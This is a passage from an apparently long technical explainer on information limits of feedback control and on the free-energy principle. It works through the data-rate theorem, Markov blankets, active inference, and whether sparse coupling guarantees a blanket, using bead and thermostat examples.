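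Some actions reduce entropy without any information about the system's state. Touchette and Lloyd mention the hand brake, which works whatever the car's speed. Similarly, a bowl brings a marble to rest at the bottom from any starting point. ΔH_open accounts for the whole reduction, so the fact that the marble always ends up in one place is not evidence that the bowl had information about where it started. Only a reduction beyond what open-loop control could achieve is evidence of feedback.

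Even then, removing entropy isn't evidence of a purpose. A controller with its sensor wired backwards would flip the bit whenever it was 0 and always leave it at 1, removing just as much entropy as a correctly wired one. Entropy measures how narrow the range of outcomes is, regardless of whether they are good or bad. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a broader class of costs, which lets an engineer count some outcomes as worse than others, but the engineer still has to supply those costs.

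Similar limits apply inside cells. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes work on how cells use chemical reactions to regulate the numbers of their own molecules. These numbers fluctuate at random, and the number of signalling events limits how well a cell can control the fluctuations.

### Keeping up with an error that grows

Touchette and Lloyd's bound covers a single action, but many systems need continual correction because small errors grow. A stick balanced on a fingertip falls faster the further it leans, so a correction that comes too late may be useless. Controlling such a system therefore requires information to arrive at some minimum rate.

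Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study the simplest case:

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ + zₙ − uₙ

Here xₙ is the error at step n, a is the factor by which the error grows without correction, zₙ is a random disturbance, and uₙ is the controller's correction. The only information the controller receives at each step is one of M possible messages about the error.

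Suppose the error doubles at each step, so a = 2, and no disturbance is larger than B. If the controller knows the error lies between −L and L, one bit can indicate whether it is positive or negative. That halves the range, but the doubling restores its full width, and the next disturbance can add up to B on either side. One bit per step is therefore enough to offset the doubling but not the disturbances, so the limit of the range grows from L to L + B, then to L + 2B, and so on without end.

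With three possible messages the controller can find out which third of the range contains the error. The limit then goes from L to (2/3)L + B, which settles at 3B. The controller can also manage with three messages on some steps and two on the rest, if it accepts larger errors:

| Possible messages when the error doubles | Average bits per step | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every step | 1 | no limit |
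| 2 on nine steps, then 3 on the tenth | 1.06 | 30B |
| 2 and 3 alternately | 1.29 | 6B |
| 3 at every step | 1.58 | 3B |

Any average above 1 bit will do, but the closer the average gets to 1 bit, the further the system wanders. This is an instance of the data-rate theorem. In its general form, a linear system has several directions in which an error can grow or shrink, and each has an eigenvalue, λ, whose magnitude is the factor by which the error in that direction changes at each step. The theorem, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states it for systems without noise, puts the smallest sufficient capacity at the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues. In bits per step, the controller needs

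R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

where the sum includes only eigenvalues with magnitudes above 1. A system with factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The third direction costs nothing, because errors in it die out without help.

Kostina and colleagues prove that if the number of possible messages must be the same at every step, the minimum is the growth factor a rounded down, plus one. The minimum is therefore three when the error doubles, and two when a is at least 1 but less than 2, which covers many realistic systems. One bit, which can distinguish two messages, is enough for these systems even if the disturbances have no maximum size, which researchers had not known. Such disturbances are hard to handle because a rare, very large one can push the error outside the range the controller assumes, and the controller then misreads every later message.

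The solution is to give the same bit different meanings at different times. For most of a round, each bit gives the sign of the error. At the end of the round, one bit reports whether the error is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and multiplies its estimate of the range by a large factor at each step until a bit confirms that the error is inside again. Then it goes back to reading the bits as signs. The channel is as narrow as it can be while still conveying anything, and the controller makes up for this with memory and a schedule it shares with the sensor.

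Noise in the channel makes the task harder in a way that capacity doesn't measure, because it can delay correct information. If a bit arrives ten steps late, an error that doubles at each step has already grown about a thousandfold. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a capacity of at least log₂ λ is still necessary over a noisy channel. It also shows that, over a broad class of noisy channels, the probability of a large error can't fall faster than a power law in the error's size, so occasional large errors are unavoidable. Part II of the work finds that each unstable eigenvalue adds its own requirement for a reliable stream of messages. Two parts with channels of equal capacity may therefore differ greatly in what they can keep stable, depending on how quickly transmission mistakes are corrected.

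The formula also depends on the system being linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that holding a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Living things are rarely linear, so the theorem applies to them at best near a particular balance point.

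### The same limits for thermostats and people

These results apply whatever the controller is made of, so they can rule out some claims. If someone says that a part holds an unstable quantity steady by feedback, but the part's channel carries fewer bits than the data-rate theorem requires, then either the claim is false or there is another channel. But a wide enough channel doesn't show that the part is an agent, because the part may not be using that capacity.

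A thermostat is an easy case because an unheated room drifts towards the outdoor temperature. Errors shrink by themselves, so the data-rate theorem requires no information to keep them within bounds. Holding the room close to 20 degrees in changing weather does require information, which a simple thermostat gets from a sensor that indicates only whether the room is too cold. A person turning a heater on and off by hand would face the same limit on what feedback could achieve.

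Balancing a stick is harder. For a weight on top of a light rod one metre long, a small lean grows by a factor of about 23 each second, so the balancer needs at least 4.5 bits of information per second about how the rod is moving. A 25-centimetre rod needs twice that, which fits the common experience that short sticks are harder to balance. These figures depend on gravity and the length of the rod, and are the same for a person, a trained seal or a motor with a tilt sensor.

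## How does the free-energy principle describe a part as an agent?

The free-energy principle describes a part behind a Markov blanket as if it made inferences about the outside and acted on it. It starts from the fact that some parts persist, rather than from limits that apply equally to people and motors and so can't show which of them is an agent. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say that many biological theories address what things must do in order to exist, whereas the principle addresses what things must do if they exist. They also call the principle almost tautological and say that, as a mathematical statement, it isn't falsifiable. What it shows about agents therefore depends on which steps in its derivation are assumptions, theorems or interpretations.

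A reader can follow most of the derivation by hand with an example of three beads. The beads sit in a row in a liquid, with a wall at each end, and identical springs link each bead to its neighbours and the outer beads to the walls. The liquid's molecules jostle the beads at random, and the liquid is so thick that a bead stops as soon as nothing pulls it (physicists call such motion overdamped). The left bead represents the outside, the middle bead the boundary and the right bead the inside. Their displacements from their resting places are η, b and μ, respectively.

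### A noisy system with a steady state

The derivation begins by assuming that the whole system obeys a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state of the system, f(x) is its flow, meaning its average motion from that state, and ω is random noise. The noise has a Gaussian distribution and no memory of its earlier values. Its strength is Γ, a matrix equal to half its covariance. In suitable units, Γ is 1 for each bead, and the beads obey

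dη/dt = −2η + b + noise

db/dt = η − 2b + μ + noise

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise

with separate noise for each.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* that the theory also takes the existence of a steady state as an axiom and doesn't usually address how a system reaches it. They compare an organism's steady state to its phenotype, the recognisable pattern of states it stays in while it lives.

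For the beads, we can calculate the steady state. It is a Gaussian distribution with the precision matrix (the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances)

Π = [2, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 2]

where semicolons separate the rows. Writing ℑ for surprisal, and using natural logarithms from here on,

ℑ = −log p = η² + b² + μ² − ηb − bμ + constant

This is also the energy stored in the springs, measured in units of thermal energy. An arrangement of the beads is surprising if it stretches or squeezes the springs a lot.

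The next step is a theorem. If such a system has a steady state, one can always write its flow as

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ

where ∇ℑ is the direction in which surprisal rises most steeply. (If Q varies from state to state, the formula needs a correction term.) The part with Γ is the dissipative flow, which runs downhill towards more probable states and offsets the spreading effect of the noise. The part with Q is the solenoidal flow. Q is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign, so the terms of ∇ℑ·Q∇ℑ cancel in pairs. That product is the rate at which solenoidal flow changes surprisal. Since it is zero, solenoidal flow only carries the system around among equally probable states. Friston and colleagues compare it to stirring coffee, which doesn't dissolve sugar by itself but helps the sugar spread.

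The beads have no solenoidal flow. The right bead's average motion, −2μ + b, is exactly the downhill slope of surprisal with respect to μ. The beads are therefore at thermal equilibrium, unlike an organism, which uses energy to stay in its steady state and has cycles such as breathing. The theorem covers both the beads and organisms. It implies that passive objects also drift on average towards states they often occupy, so this drift alone isn't evidence of a goal.

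### The boundary and the synchronisation map

The derivation now divides the variables into internal, external and blanket states, and assumes that the internal and external states are independent once the blanket states are known. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* defines a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket, so the assumption holds for things by definition. This doesn't settle whether sparse coupling guarantees a blanket, which is disputed.

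For the beads, we can check the condition by rearranging the surprisal:

ℑ = (η − b/2)² + (μ − b/2)² + b²/2 + constant

No term contains both η and μ, so the outer beads are independent given b. Each then has a bell-shaped distribution centred on b/2, with a variance of ½. When b is unknown, the outer beads have a correlation of one third and share about 0.085 bits of information.

If the middle bead is at 2, for example, the expected position of each outer bead is 1. Someone who knew only the right bead's expected position could therefore work out the left bead's. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, call the function that does this the synchronisation map, σ:

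σ(expected internal state given b) = expected external state given b

For three beads with identical springs, σ leaves its input unchanged. If the spring between the right bead and its wall were twice as stiff, the right bead's expected position would be b/3, and σ would multiply its input by 1.5. Da Costa and colleagues use the same matrix as an example, but with plus signs instead of minus signs, so the expected positions are −b/2.

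The synchronisation map doesn't always exist. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Suppose we cut the spring between the middle and right beads. The right bead's expected position is then 0 wherever the middle bead is, while the left bead's is still b/2, so no function can give the left bead's expected position from the right bead's. The Markov blanket is still there after the cut, so a blanket alone doesn't guarantee the map. The map can also fail to exist if there are too few internal variables to reflect all the differences in the blanket that the expected external state depends on. But if there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, and we pick the couplings between them at random, the map exists with probability 1.

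The theorem concerns expected states, and a bead is rarely at its expected position. Given the middle bead's position b, the right bead's position varies around b/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If we use the right bead's actual position to estimate the left bead's expected position, the mean squared error is 0.5, twice the error of always guessing zero. The right bead "encodes" the left bead's expected position only if we average the right bead's position over many occasions when the middle bead was in the same place.

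### Reading the inside as a belief

So far the derivation has described only probabilities and motion. The next step assigns each internal state μ a probability distribution over external states, q_μ(η), and interprets this distribution as a belief. For the beads, q_μ is a bell curve centred on σ(μ) with a variance of ½. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) uses "belief" only for a probability distribution, not for a thought that could be true or false, and says that such systems "look as if" they estimate the causes of their sensory states.

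The belief can be more or less accurate. Variational free energy combines its inaccuracy with the surprisal of the part's own state:

F(b, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η|b)] − log p(b, μ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. It measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are the same. Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprisal of the blanket and internal states. Statisticians minimise the same quantity when an exact calculation of the probabilities of hidden causes would take too long. (It isn't the free energy of thermodynamics. The entropy involved is that of the beliefs about external states, not that of the internal states themselves.)

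For the beads, D is (μ − b/2)², and the surprisal of b and μ together is (μ − b/2)² + b²/2 plus a constant. Therefore

F = 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2 + constant

Suppose the middle bead is held at 2 and the right bead is at 3. The belief then puts the left bead at 3 on average, but the correct average is 1. Ignoring the constant, D is 4 nats, surprisal is 6 nats and F is 10 nats. The spring pulls the right bead towards 1, where F is 2 nats, at an average speed of 4. The right bead's average velocity is always −2(μ − b/2), which is half the downhill slope of F, so on average it moves towards the position that minimises free energy.

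Given the synchronisation map, it is a theorem that the expected internal state minimises F. Calling the movement inference is an interpretation, and whether it is justified is a question for later. The spring would pull the bead in the same way if nobody read the bead's position as a belief. The description is also symmetrical. Friston and colleagues note that one could swap the labels and describe the outside as tracking the inside. In the row of beads, each outer bead encodes the other's mean equally well.

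In more complicated systems, free energy doesn't fall at every moment. Da Costa and colleagues simulated systems returning to their steady state from a very improbable blanket state. Averaged over many runs, free energy fell almost continuously in one example but rose at times in another. It rose because solenoidal flow first carried the system away from accurate predictions, though the same flow made the system reach its steady state sooner.

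### Sensory states, active states and goals

The middle bead responds to both outer beads and pulls on both, so a single blanket variable doesn't distinguish sensing from acting. The full theory divides the blanket into sensory states, s, and active states, a. It also assumes that internal states don't directly influence sensory states and that external states don't directly influence active states. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of the membrane, and the active states those of the protein filaments that push against it from beneath.

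Four beads in the order η, s, a, μ fit the pattern, because the left bead pulls directly only on s and the right bead only on a. But the synchronisation map fails if one conditions on the whole blanket. The right bead's expected position is then a/2 and the left bead's is s/2, so the same expected internal state can go with many expected external ones. Friston and colleagues condition on the sensory states alone. If s is 3, the expected positions are 1.5 for the left bead, 2 for a and 1 for the right bead, and a map that multiplies by 1.5 does exist. (They restrict the straightforward use of the theory to parts in which the internal and active states each outnumber the sensory ones, so four beads are still too few.)

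For Gaussian systems, Da Costa and colleagues show that the expected active and internal states, given the sensory states, minimise free energy. They then interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal. The centre of the steady-state distribution becomes a set-point, and the precision matrix determines the penalty for each departure from it. In one simulation, a surprising sensory state was followed by damped oscillations in which the active states rose as the sensory states fell, and so seemed to compensate for them. This looks much like the behaviour of a feedback controller. But the calculation takes the steady state as given, so any system with a steady state would have a "preference" in this sense.

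Active inference turns this description into a way of building models. Perception and action both reduce free energy, and a goal is a prediction that the agent holds so strongly that evidence hardly changes it. Consider a heating system whose model predicts a room temperature of 20 degrees, while its thermometer, with an error variance of 1, reads 17. If m is the system's estimate of the temperature and v is the variance of its prediction, then, apart from constants,

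F = (17 − m)²/2 + (m − 20)²/(2v)

With a weak prediction (v = 100), the best estimate is 17.03 degrees and F is only 0.04 nats, so changing the estimate has removed nearly all the error. With a strong prediction (v = 0.01), the best estimate is 19.97 degrees and F is still 4.5 nats. The system can remove most of that only by turning on the heater, which changes the reading. The same equation therefore describes a system that accepts what it senses or one that tries to change it, depending on v.

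Friston and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simulated arm that produces something like handwriting. The agent's model contains a series of imaginary points that attract its finger in turn. This model is wrong about the world, because the real arm is just a set of joints obeying Newton's laws. But it predicts what the agent would feel and see if the points were real, and the joints exert whatever forces reduce the difference between prediction and sensation. As a result, the finger traces shapes like the letters j and a. One internal variable responds to downstrokes but not upstrokes, whether the agent is writing or only seeing the movement. This resembles the behaviour of mirror neurons.

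The modellers wrote these goals in by hand, whereas the general argument would suggest deriving them from the arm's steady state. The simulation shows that active inference can generate lifelike movement from a suitable model, but it doesn't show that every part with a Markov blanket contains such a model.

### Planning by expected free energy

Responding to present sensations isn't enough for an agent that has to choose between futures. For this, active inference uses expected free energy, G, which scores a whole plan:

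G(plan) = D[q(η|plan) ‖ p(η)] + expected H(s|η)

The divergence is the plan's risk, the difference between the external states the agent predicts under the plan and those it prefers. The preferences are the distribution p(η), so they are again predictions. The last term is the plan's ambiguity, the uncertainty about sensations that would remain even if the agent knew the external states. It is high in a dark room, where what the agent sees reveals little about what is there.

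For example, suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to finding food. One plan leads to a dark room where the chance of food is also 0.9, but the agent's only reading is as random as a coin toss. This plan has a risk of 0 and an ambiguity of 1 bit, so its G is 1 bit. Another plan leads to a lit room where the chance of food is 0.7 and the agent can see perfectly. This plan has a risk of 0.22 bits and an ambiguity of 0, so its G is 0.22 bits. The agent chooses the second plan because its G is lower, even though the chance of food is also lower.

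One can also rearrange G so that it rewards expected information. Friston and colleagues simulate a viewer that has to decide whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, each to the place where it expects to learn the most, and grows more confident that the face is upright. It tends not to look again at places it has just examined, because little is left to learn there.

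Deriving G from the principle also requires assuming that the part's own motion has almost no noise. Friston and colleagues call such parts precise particles and suggest that living things are like this because they are large enough for random fluctuations to average out. The beads are not precise particles, because noise constantly jostles them. For a precise particle, the most probable path of the internal and active states is the one with the lowest G. Describing that path as a plan is an interpretation. Unlike F, G is not a bound on surprisal, despite the similar names.

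### From a theory of brains to a theory of things

Millidge and colleagues divide the principle's history into two phases. In the first, which began in 2006, Friston and others argued that a brain must keep its states within a limited range to survive. The brain can't calculate the entropy of those states, so it minimises free energy, an upper bound that it can calculate.

The second phase reversed the argument. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argued that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided that it has a Markov blanket and is ergodic. A system is ergodic if, over a long enough period, the proportion of time it spends in each state equals that state's probability. Friston expected blankets almost everywhere, because distant things can't directly influence each other through short-range forces. He concluded that lifelike self-organisation is almost inevitable.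 A candle flame was an exception, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any boundary almost at once.

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) extended the theory to every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. It started from the steady state of a system away from equilibrium, rather than from the earlier ergodic density. It also let blankets nest, so that the blanket states of small things combine into the states of larger ones. It treated possible beliefs as points in a space with measurable distances between them, so that one movement of the internal states is both a physical change and a change of belief.

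By 2022 the exclusion of flames had weakened. Friston and colleagues say that their equations up to that point apply equally to systems with high and low entropy. They then distinguish "candle flames and concierges" by how much noise affects their paths.

The definition of a belief changed too. In 2013, q was initially an arbitrary distribution that depended on the internal states, and a proof was supposed to show that it matched the true probabilities of the external states. In 2022, Friston and colleagues define q as the true distribution given the sensory states, and let the most probable internal state stand for it. The divergence is then zero by definition, so free energy equals surprisal. This simplifies the mathematics, but the agreement between belief and world is no longer a result to be proved. In the bead example, F would lose its D term and equal the surprisal of b and μ.

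### From states to paths

A steady-state blanket makes the inside and outside independent at one moment, given the blanket's state at that moment. The most important recent change is a version that makes their whole histories independent, given the blanket's history and the starting states. Da Costa (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, calls this version the proper way to define a boundary. Friston and colleagues derive it directly from the pattern of couplings, without assuming a steady state.

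The change matters even for beads, because the row of three has a Markov blanket for states but not for paths. Both outer beads pull on the middle one, so its movement is a collider, like the bell in the example with two coins. If the middle bead moves right unusually fast, and the left bead was too far left to pull it that way, the right bead is more likely to have been far to the right. In the row of four, no bead responds directly to both ends, so the paths of the left and right beads are independent given their starting positions and the paths of s and a. The argument for paths depends on this division of the blanket into sensory and active states.

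Describing a system by its paths also lets Friston and colleagues replace memoryless noise with smooth noise, which is often more realistic in biology. They show that, with smooth noise and no active states, the most probable internal path obeys the same equation as a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to track hidden quantities from a stream of measurements. They argue that this goes beyond saying that internal states behave as if they were inferring. The result makes the comparison with inference much more specific, but it is still a match between equations, and a later section asks whether such a match is enough.

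### The quantum version and recent restatements

*A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2021) drops the classical theory's assumptions that systems sit in a background of space and time and that noise is random independently of any observer. It divides an isolated system into two parts that interact weakly enough to be nearly unentangled, so that each has a definite state of its own. The parts interact by writing bits on their shared boundary, which physicists call a holographic screen, and reading bits from it. The boundary holds everything that either part can learn about the other, so it serves as a Markov blanket.

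The usual formulas for surprisal and divergence aren't well defined in this setting, so Fields and colleagues use a prediction error instead. A part looks at some region of the boundary using a quantum reference frame, a physical system that gives its readings a meaning, as a ruler or a clock does. The prediction error is the difference between the part's model of how the bits in that region change and how they have changed. *The inner screen model of consciousness (2023)* defines it more simply as the difference between the bits a system last wrote and the bits it then reads. Under the quantum principle, a part will act to minimise the error for each reference frame it can use. Each frame needs its own error because some quantum measurements, such as position and momentum, are incompatible, and no single error could cover them all.

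In the quantum version of the free-energy principle, minimising the error drives the part and its surroundings, in the long run, towards entanglement, a state in which neither has a definite state of its own. The process that is supposed to preserve a thing's identity would therefore end its separateness if it continued without limit. Fields and colleagues link this to the conservation of information, a basic law of quantum theory. They also say that the quantum version extends cognitive language well beyond what people would ordinarily call things, for example to quantum fields. Their simplest "trivial agent" chooses only how to read and write the boundary as a whole, and it satisfies the principle trivially.

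Recent accounts set out the steps of the classical principle more carefully. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) writes that systems that maintain themselves can be described as if they minimised free energy "under suitable assumptions". De Vries also derives planning by expected free energy as a case of minimising variational free energy, so perception and planning share one objective. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) first shows that the system's dynamics can be written equivalently in terms of free energy, and only then interprets that formulation as Bayesian inference.

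Another approach connects the principle with maximum entropy, a method for choosing the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what is known. Ramstead and colleagues present the two as complementary views of the same system. The free-energy view describes the part's apparent beliefs about the outside, and the maximum-entropy view describes an outside observer's beliefs about the part. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation (2026)* gives the mathematical link: maximising entropy under constraints is equivalent to minimising a free energy whose energy term comes from those constraints. For the beads, the constraint is the average energy stored in the springs, and maximising entropy produces the same bell-shaped steady state without referring to one bead's beliefs about another.

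## Does sparse coupling guarantee a Markov blanket?

The derivation of the free-energy principle assumes that a part's inside and outside are independent given the state of its boundary. According to *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, Friston argued in 2013 that Markov blankets are pervasive in natural systems where short-range interactions dominate.

Short-range forces make couplings sparse, but sparse coupling does not always produce a Markov blanket. A system with only three variables can be a counterexample.

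### A one-way chain

Suppose the weather warms a wall and the wall warms a slow thermometer fixed to its inner side. The thermometer is too small to cool the wall noticeably, and the wall has no noticeable effect on the weather. Let η, b and μ be the temperatures of the outdoor air, the wall and the thermometer, each measured from its average. Each decays towards zero at rate 1, and the one before drives it at rate 1:

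dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = η − b + noise

dμ/dt = b − μ + noise

The three noises are independent and equally strong, with Γ = 1. The outside can affect the inside only through the boundary, and the inside affects nothing.

In the steady state, the noise adds variance exactly as fast as the flow removes it. Aguilera and colleagues express this balance with the Lyapunov equation:

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0

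J is the matrix of couplings, Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of the equation can be solved in turn. The entry for η with itself is −2Σ_ηη + 2 = 0, so the variance of η is 1. The entry for η and b is Σ_ηη − 2Σ_ηb = 0, so their covariance is ½. Continuing down the chain gives

Σ = [1, 1/2, 1/4; 1/2, 3/2, 7/8; 1/4, 7/8, 15/8]

For Gaussian variables, the covariance that remains between η and μ for someone who knows b is

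Σ_ημ − Σ_ηb Σ_bμ / Σ_bb = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations that remain after conditioning on the boundary gives a partial correlation of −0.039. A Markov blanket requires exactly zero. Given the boundary's present state, the inside and outside still share 0.0011 bits of information, which is small but means that they aren't conditionally independent.

This happens because the inside reflects the boundary's past. Suppose the wall is at its average temperature on an unusually hot day. It has probably been warming up, so it was probably colder an hour ago. The thermometer lags behind the wall, so it probably still reads low. Hot weather therefore goes with a low reading, and the correlation is negative. In the equations, given b now, the covariance between η now and b at a time τ earlier is −(τ/6)e^(−τ). The thermometer adds up the wall's earlier temperatures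 with weights of e^(−τ), and the weighted total of these covariances is also negative, at −1/24.

The leak depends heavily on how strongly each variable drives the next:

| Driving rate | Correlation between outside and inside | Partial correlation given the boundary's present state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | −0.000006 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.48 |

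When the driving rate c is small, the covariance that remains between the inside and outside, given the boundary's state, is about −c⁴/16, so halving c makes it sixteen times smaller. At c = 5, conditioning on the boundary's state strengthens the correlation between the inside and outside.

A boundary that drives both sides leaves a stronger partial correlation between them than the chain does. If b drives η and μ at rate 1 and neither affects b, the partial correlation between η and μ given b is +0.2, because both are still responding to b's earlier values.

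The chain still has a synchronisation map. Given b, the expected outdoor temperature is b/3 and the expected reading is 7b/12, so multiplying the expected reading by 4/7 gives the expected outdoor temperature. Aguilera and colleagues show that in linear systems such a map exists if there are enough variables with suitable covariances, whether or not there is a blanket, so finding a map is not evidence of a blanket.

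### How circulation hides a dependence

The split between dissipative and solenoidal flow explains how a coupling can be zero while a dependence remains. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of surprisal, so that H_ημ is zero exactly when η and μ are independent given everything else. In a linear system J = (Q − Γ)H, and the coupling from the inside to the outside is

J_ημ = −Γ_η H_ημ + Σ Q_ηi H_iμ

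where the sum runs over every variable i other than η. The first term comes from the dependence between inside and outside, and the sum comes from solenoidal flow.

Without solenoidal flow the sum disappears, and J_ημ can be zero only if H_ημ is zero too. Sparse coupling therefore guarantees a blanket at thermal equilibrium, as in the row of three beads. This is true even for nonlinear systems, provided the noise on each variable is independent and has constant strength.

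With solenoidal flow, the terms can cancel. For the one-way chain they are

J_ημ = −4/109 + 24/109 − 20/109 = 0

The inside has no influence on the outside, yet H_ημ is nonzero (4/109). The 2013 argument works for systems at equilibrium but can fail for those away from it. This is awkward for a theory of living things, because no living organism is at equilibrium.

### How much symmetry a blanket needs

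To find out how typical the chain is as a counterexample, Aguilera and colleagues analysed linear systems with all four kinds of state: external (η), sensory (s), active (a) and internal (μ). They assumed weak couplings and worked out Σ, H and Q as series in powers of the couplings. They then checked two conditions that the derivation needed, a Markov blanket and the absence of solenoidal flow between different groups of states. If there is such solenoidal flow, the average flow doesn't follow the slope of free energy.

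If one ignores everything beyond the first power of the couplings, the blanket condition always holds. At the second power it usually fails. With one variable in each group, the remaining dependence is proportional to

c_ηs c_μs + c_ηa c_μa

where c_ηs is the influence of s on η, and so on. Each product is nonzero only if a single boundary variable drives both the inside and the outside. The sum is zero if no boundary variable does this, or if the two products happen to cancel.

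Aguilera and colleagues identify two arrangements that pass this test. In one, influence travels one way around a loop, from the external states to the sensory, internal and active states in turn, then back to the external states. In the other, the sensory and active states form two separate layers. When the couplings are stronger, neither arrangement generally keeps its Markov blanket unless the couplings are perfectly symmetric.

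The solenoidal condition is stricter. To a first approximation, the solenoidal flow between two variables is proportional to the difference between their influences on each other, so it vanishes only if the influences are equal. In the free-energy partition, external states can't directly influence active states, so under this condition active states can't directly influence external states either. By the same reasoning, sensory states can't directly influence internal ones. The remaining links form a row, η–s–a–μ, with equal influence in both directions across each link.

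With one variable in each group, the partition allows eight couplings between groups. Symmetry requires three pairs of these to match and the other two couplings to be zero, which makes five exact equalities. If the noise is equal too, any system that satisfies all five is at thermal equilibrium. The row of four beads satisfies them, but few sense organs would, because an eye that responded to a lamp would have to affect the lamp just as strongly. Larger groups can have circulation within them but not between them. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in a very narrow range of parameters, and point out that living things rely on asymmetric exchanges to keep their insides different from their surroundings.

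The argument is strong for the systems they studied, but it has two limits. The exact equalities make suitable systems look rarer than they may be for practical purposes, because a system that nearly satisfies them has only a small leak. The analysis also covers only linear systems. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinearity to make matters worse, but they leave that question to later work. (Their objection to the theory's use of average flow is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

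### Adding the missing conditions

Martin Biehl and colleagues showed that the pattern of couplings and the existence of a Markov blanket don't imply each other. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, defenders of the principle accepted that this is generally true and restricted the principle to systems that have both. This removes the contradiction but leaves open how many real systems qualify.

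Heins and Da Costa worked out what such a system needs. If J_ημ is zero, then in the linear case the inside and outside variables are conditionally independent exactly when

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0

where i again runs over every variable except η. In the one-way chain, this sum is 24/109 − 20/109 = 4/109, so the chain fails.

One way to meet the condition is to rule out solenoidal flow between the external and sensory states and the active and internal states. Friston and colleagues build this restriction into what they call the normal form of the flow. In a linear system, the normal form does guarantee a blanket. The influence of the external states on the active and internal states is then the block of Q − Γ for the active and internal states, multiplied by the entries of H that connect them to the external states. That block always has an inverse, so the influence can be zero only if all those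 entries are zero.

This again requires exact equalities, but fewer of them. With one variable of each kind and equal noise, there are three instead of five. The sensory and active states must influence each other equally. Active states may directly influence the outside, and sensory states may directly influence the inside, but the rest of the system determines the strength of both influences. The system no longer has to be at equilibrium.

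Friston and colleagues also narrow "sparse coupling" to cases in which every term in the expansion of J is individually zero, which excludes cancellation by definition. The one-way chain is then not sparsely coupled, even though its two ends do not directly influence each other. Sparse coupling in this sense guarantees conditional independence, but a system with only short-range forces may no longer count as sparsely coupled.

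Nonlinear systems need a further condition, because their solenoidal flow can vary from state to state. Heins and Da Costa show that independence follows more readily if the flow is local, meaning that the solenoidal coupling between two variables depends only on those two. They consider local flow plausible for cells, neurons and groups of animals that interact at close range, but leave checking realistic models to future work. They also agree with Aguilera and colleagues that, in general, coupling is not straightforwardly related to conditional independence.

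### The sparse coupling conjecture

A bolder response is that the counterexamples arise only in small, linear systems. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021) proposed the sparse coupling conjecture in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*. Under this conjecture, two variables in a sufficiently large and nonlinear system are independent given all the others if at least one of them doesn't directly influence the other.

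Their argument starts from the same expansion. If a coupling is zero in every state, either every term is zero or the terms cancel in every state. In a nonlinear system the terms vary, so they could cancel in every state only if their mathematical forms matched exactly. They expect this to be extremely rare, although they acknowledge that such cancellations predominate in linear systems.

The conjecture covers even neighbours, provided that the influence between them runs one way. In the one-way chain, the outside drives the boundary but the boundary doesn't drive the outside. Their partial correlation given the inside is 0.37, whereas the conjecture would require zero if it applied to linear systems. The dependence arises because the effects of the influence accumulate. The wall's temperature depends on earlier weather, and today's weather is evidence about yesterday's, so today's weather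 is also evidence about the wall's temperature. The paper's suggested intuition, that an influence helps to predict how a variable is moving but reveals nothing about where it is, leaves out this accumulation.

Their worked example joins two copies of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that came from a model of convection and is known for its chaotic behaviour. The copies interact only through their first variables. These two variables form the blanket, the other two variables of one copy are the inside, and those of the other copy are the outside. The researchers found the expected zeros in H and report that simulations confirmed them, with partial correlations approaching zero as the runs got longer.

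The example shows that a chaotic system can have a blanket, but it isn't good evidence that most do. The simulation used an approximation built to have a Gaussian steady state, and its flow differs from that of the Lorenz equations. The coupling between the two copies was also set equal in both directions, the kind of symmetry that Aguilera and colleagues had found so restrictive.

### What weak blankets give up

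*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) offers a proof of a weakened form of the conjecture. It uses Heins and Da Costa's sum as a "blanket index" for each pair of one outside and one inside variable, then adds these up to get an index for the whole system. An ordinary Markov blanket requires every pair's index to be zero, while a weak one requires only that the total be small compared with its largest possible value. The definition gives no threshold for "small".

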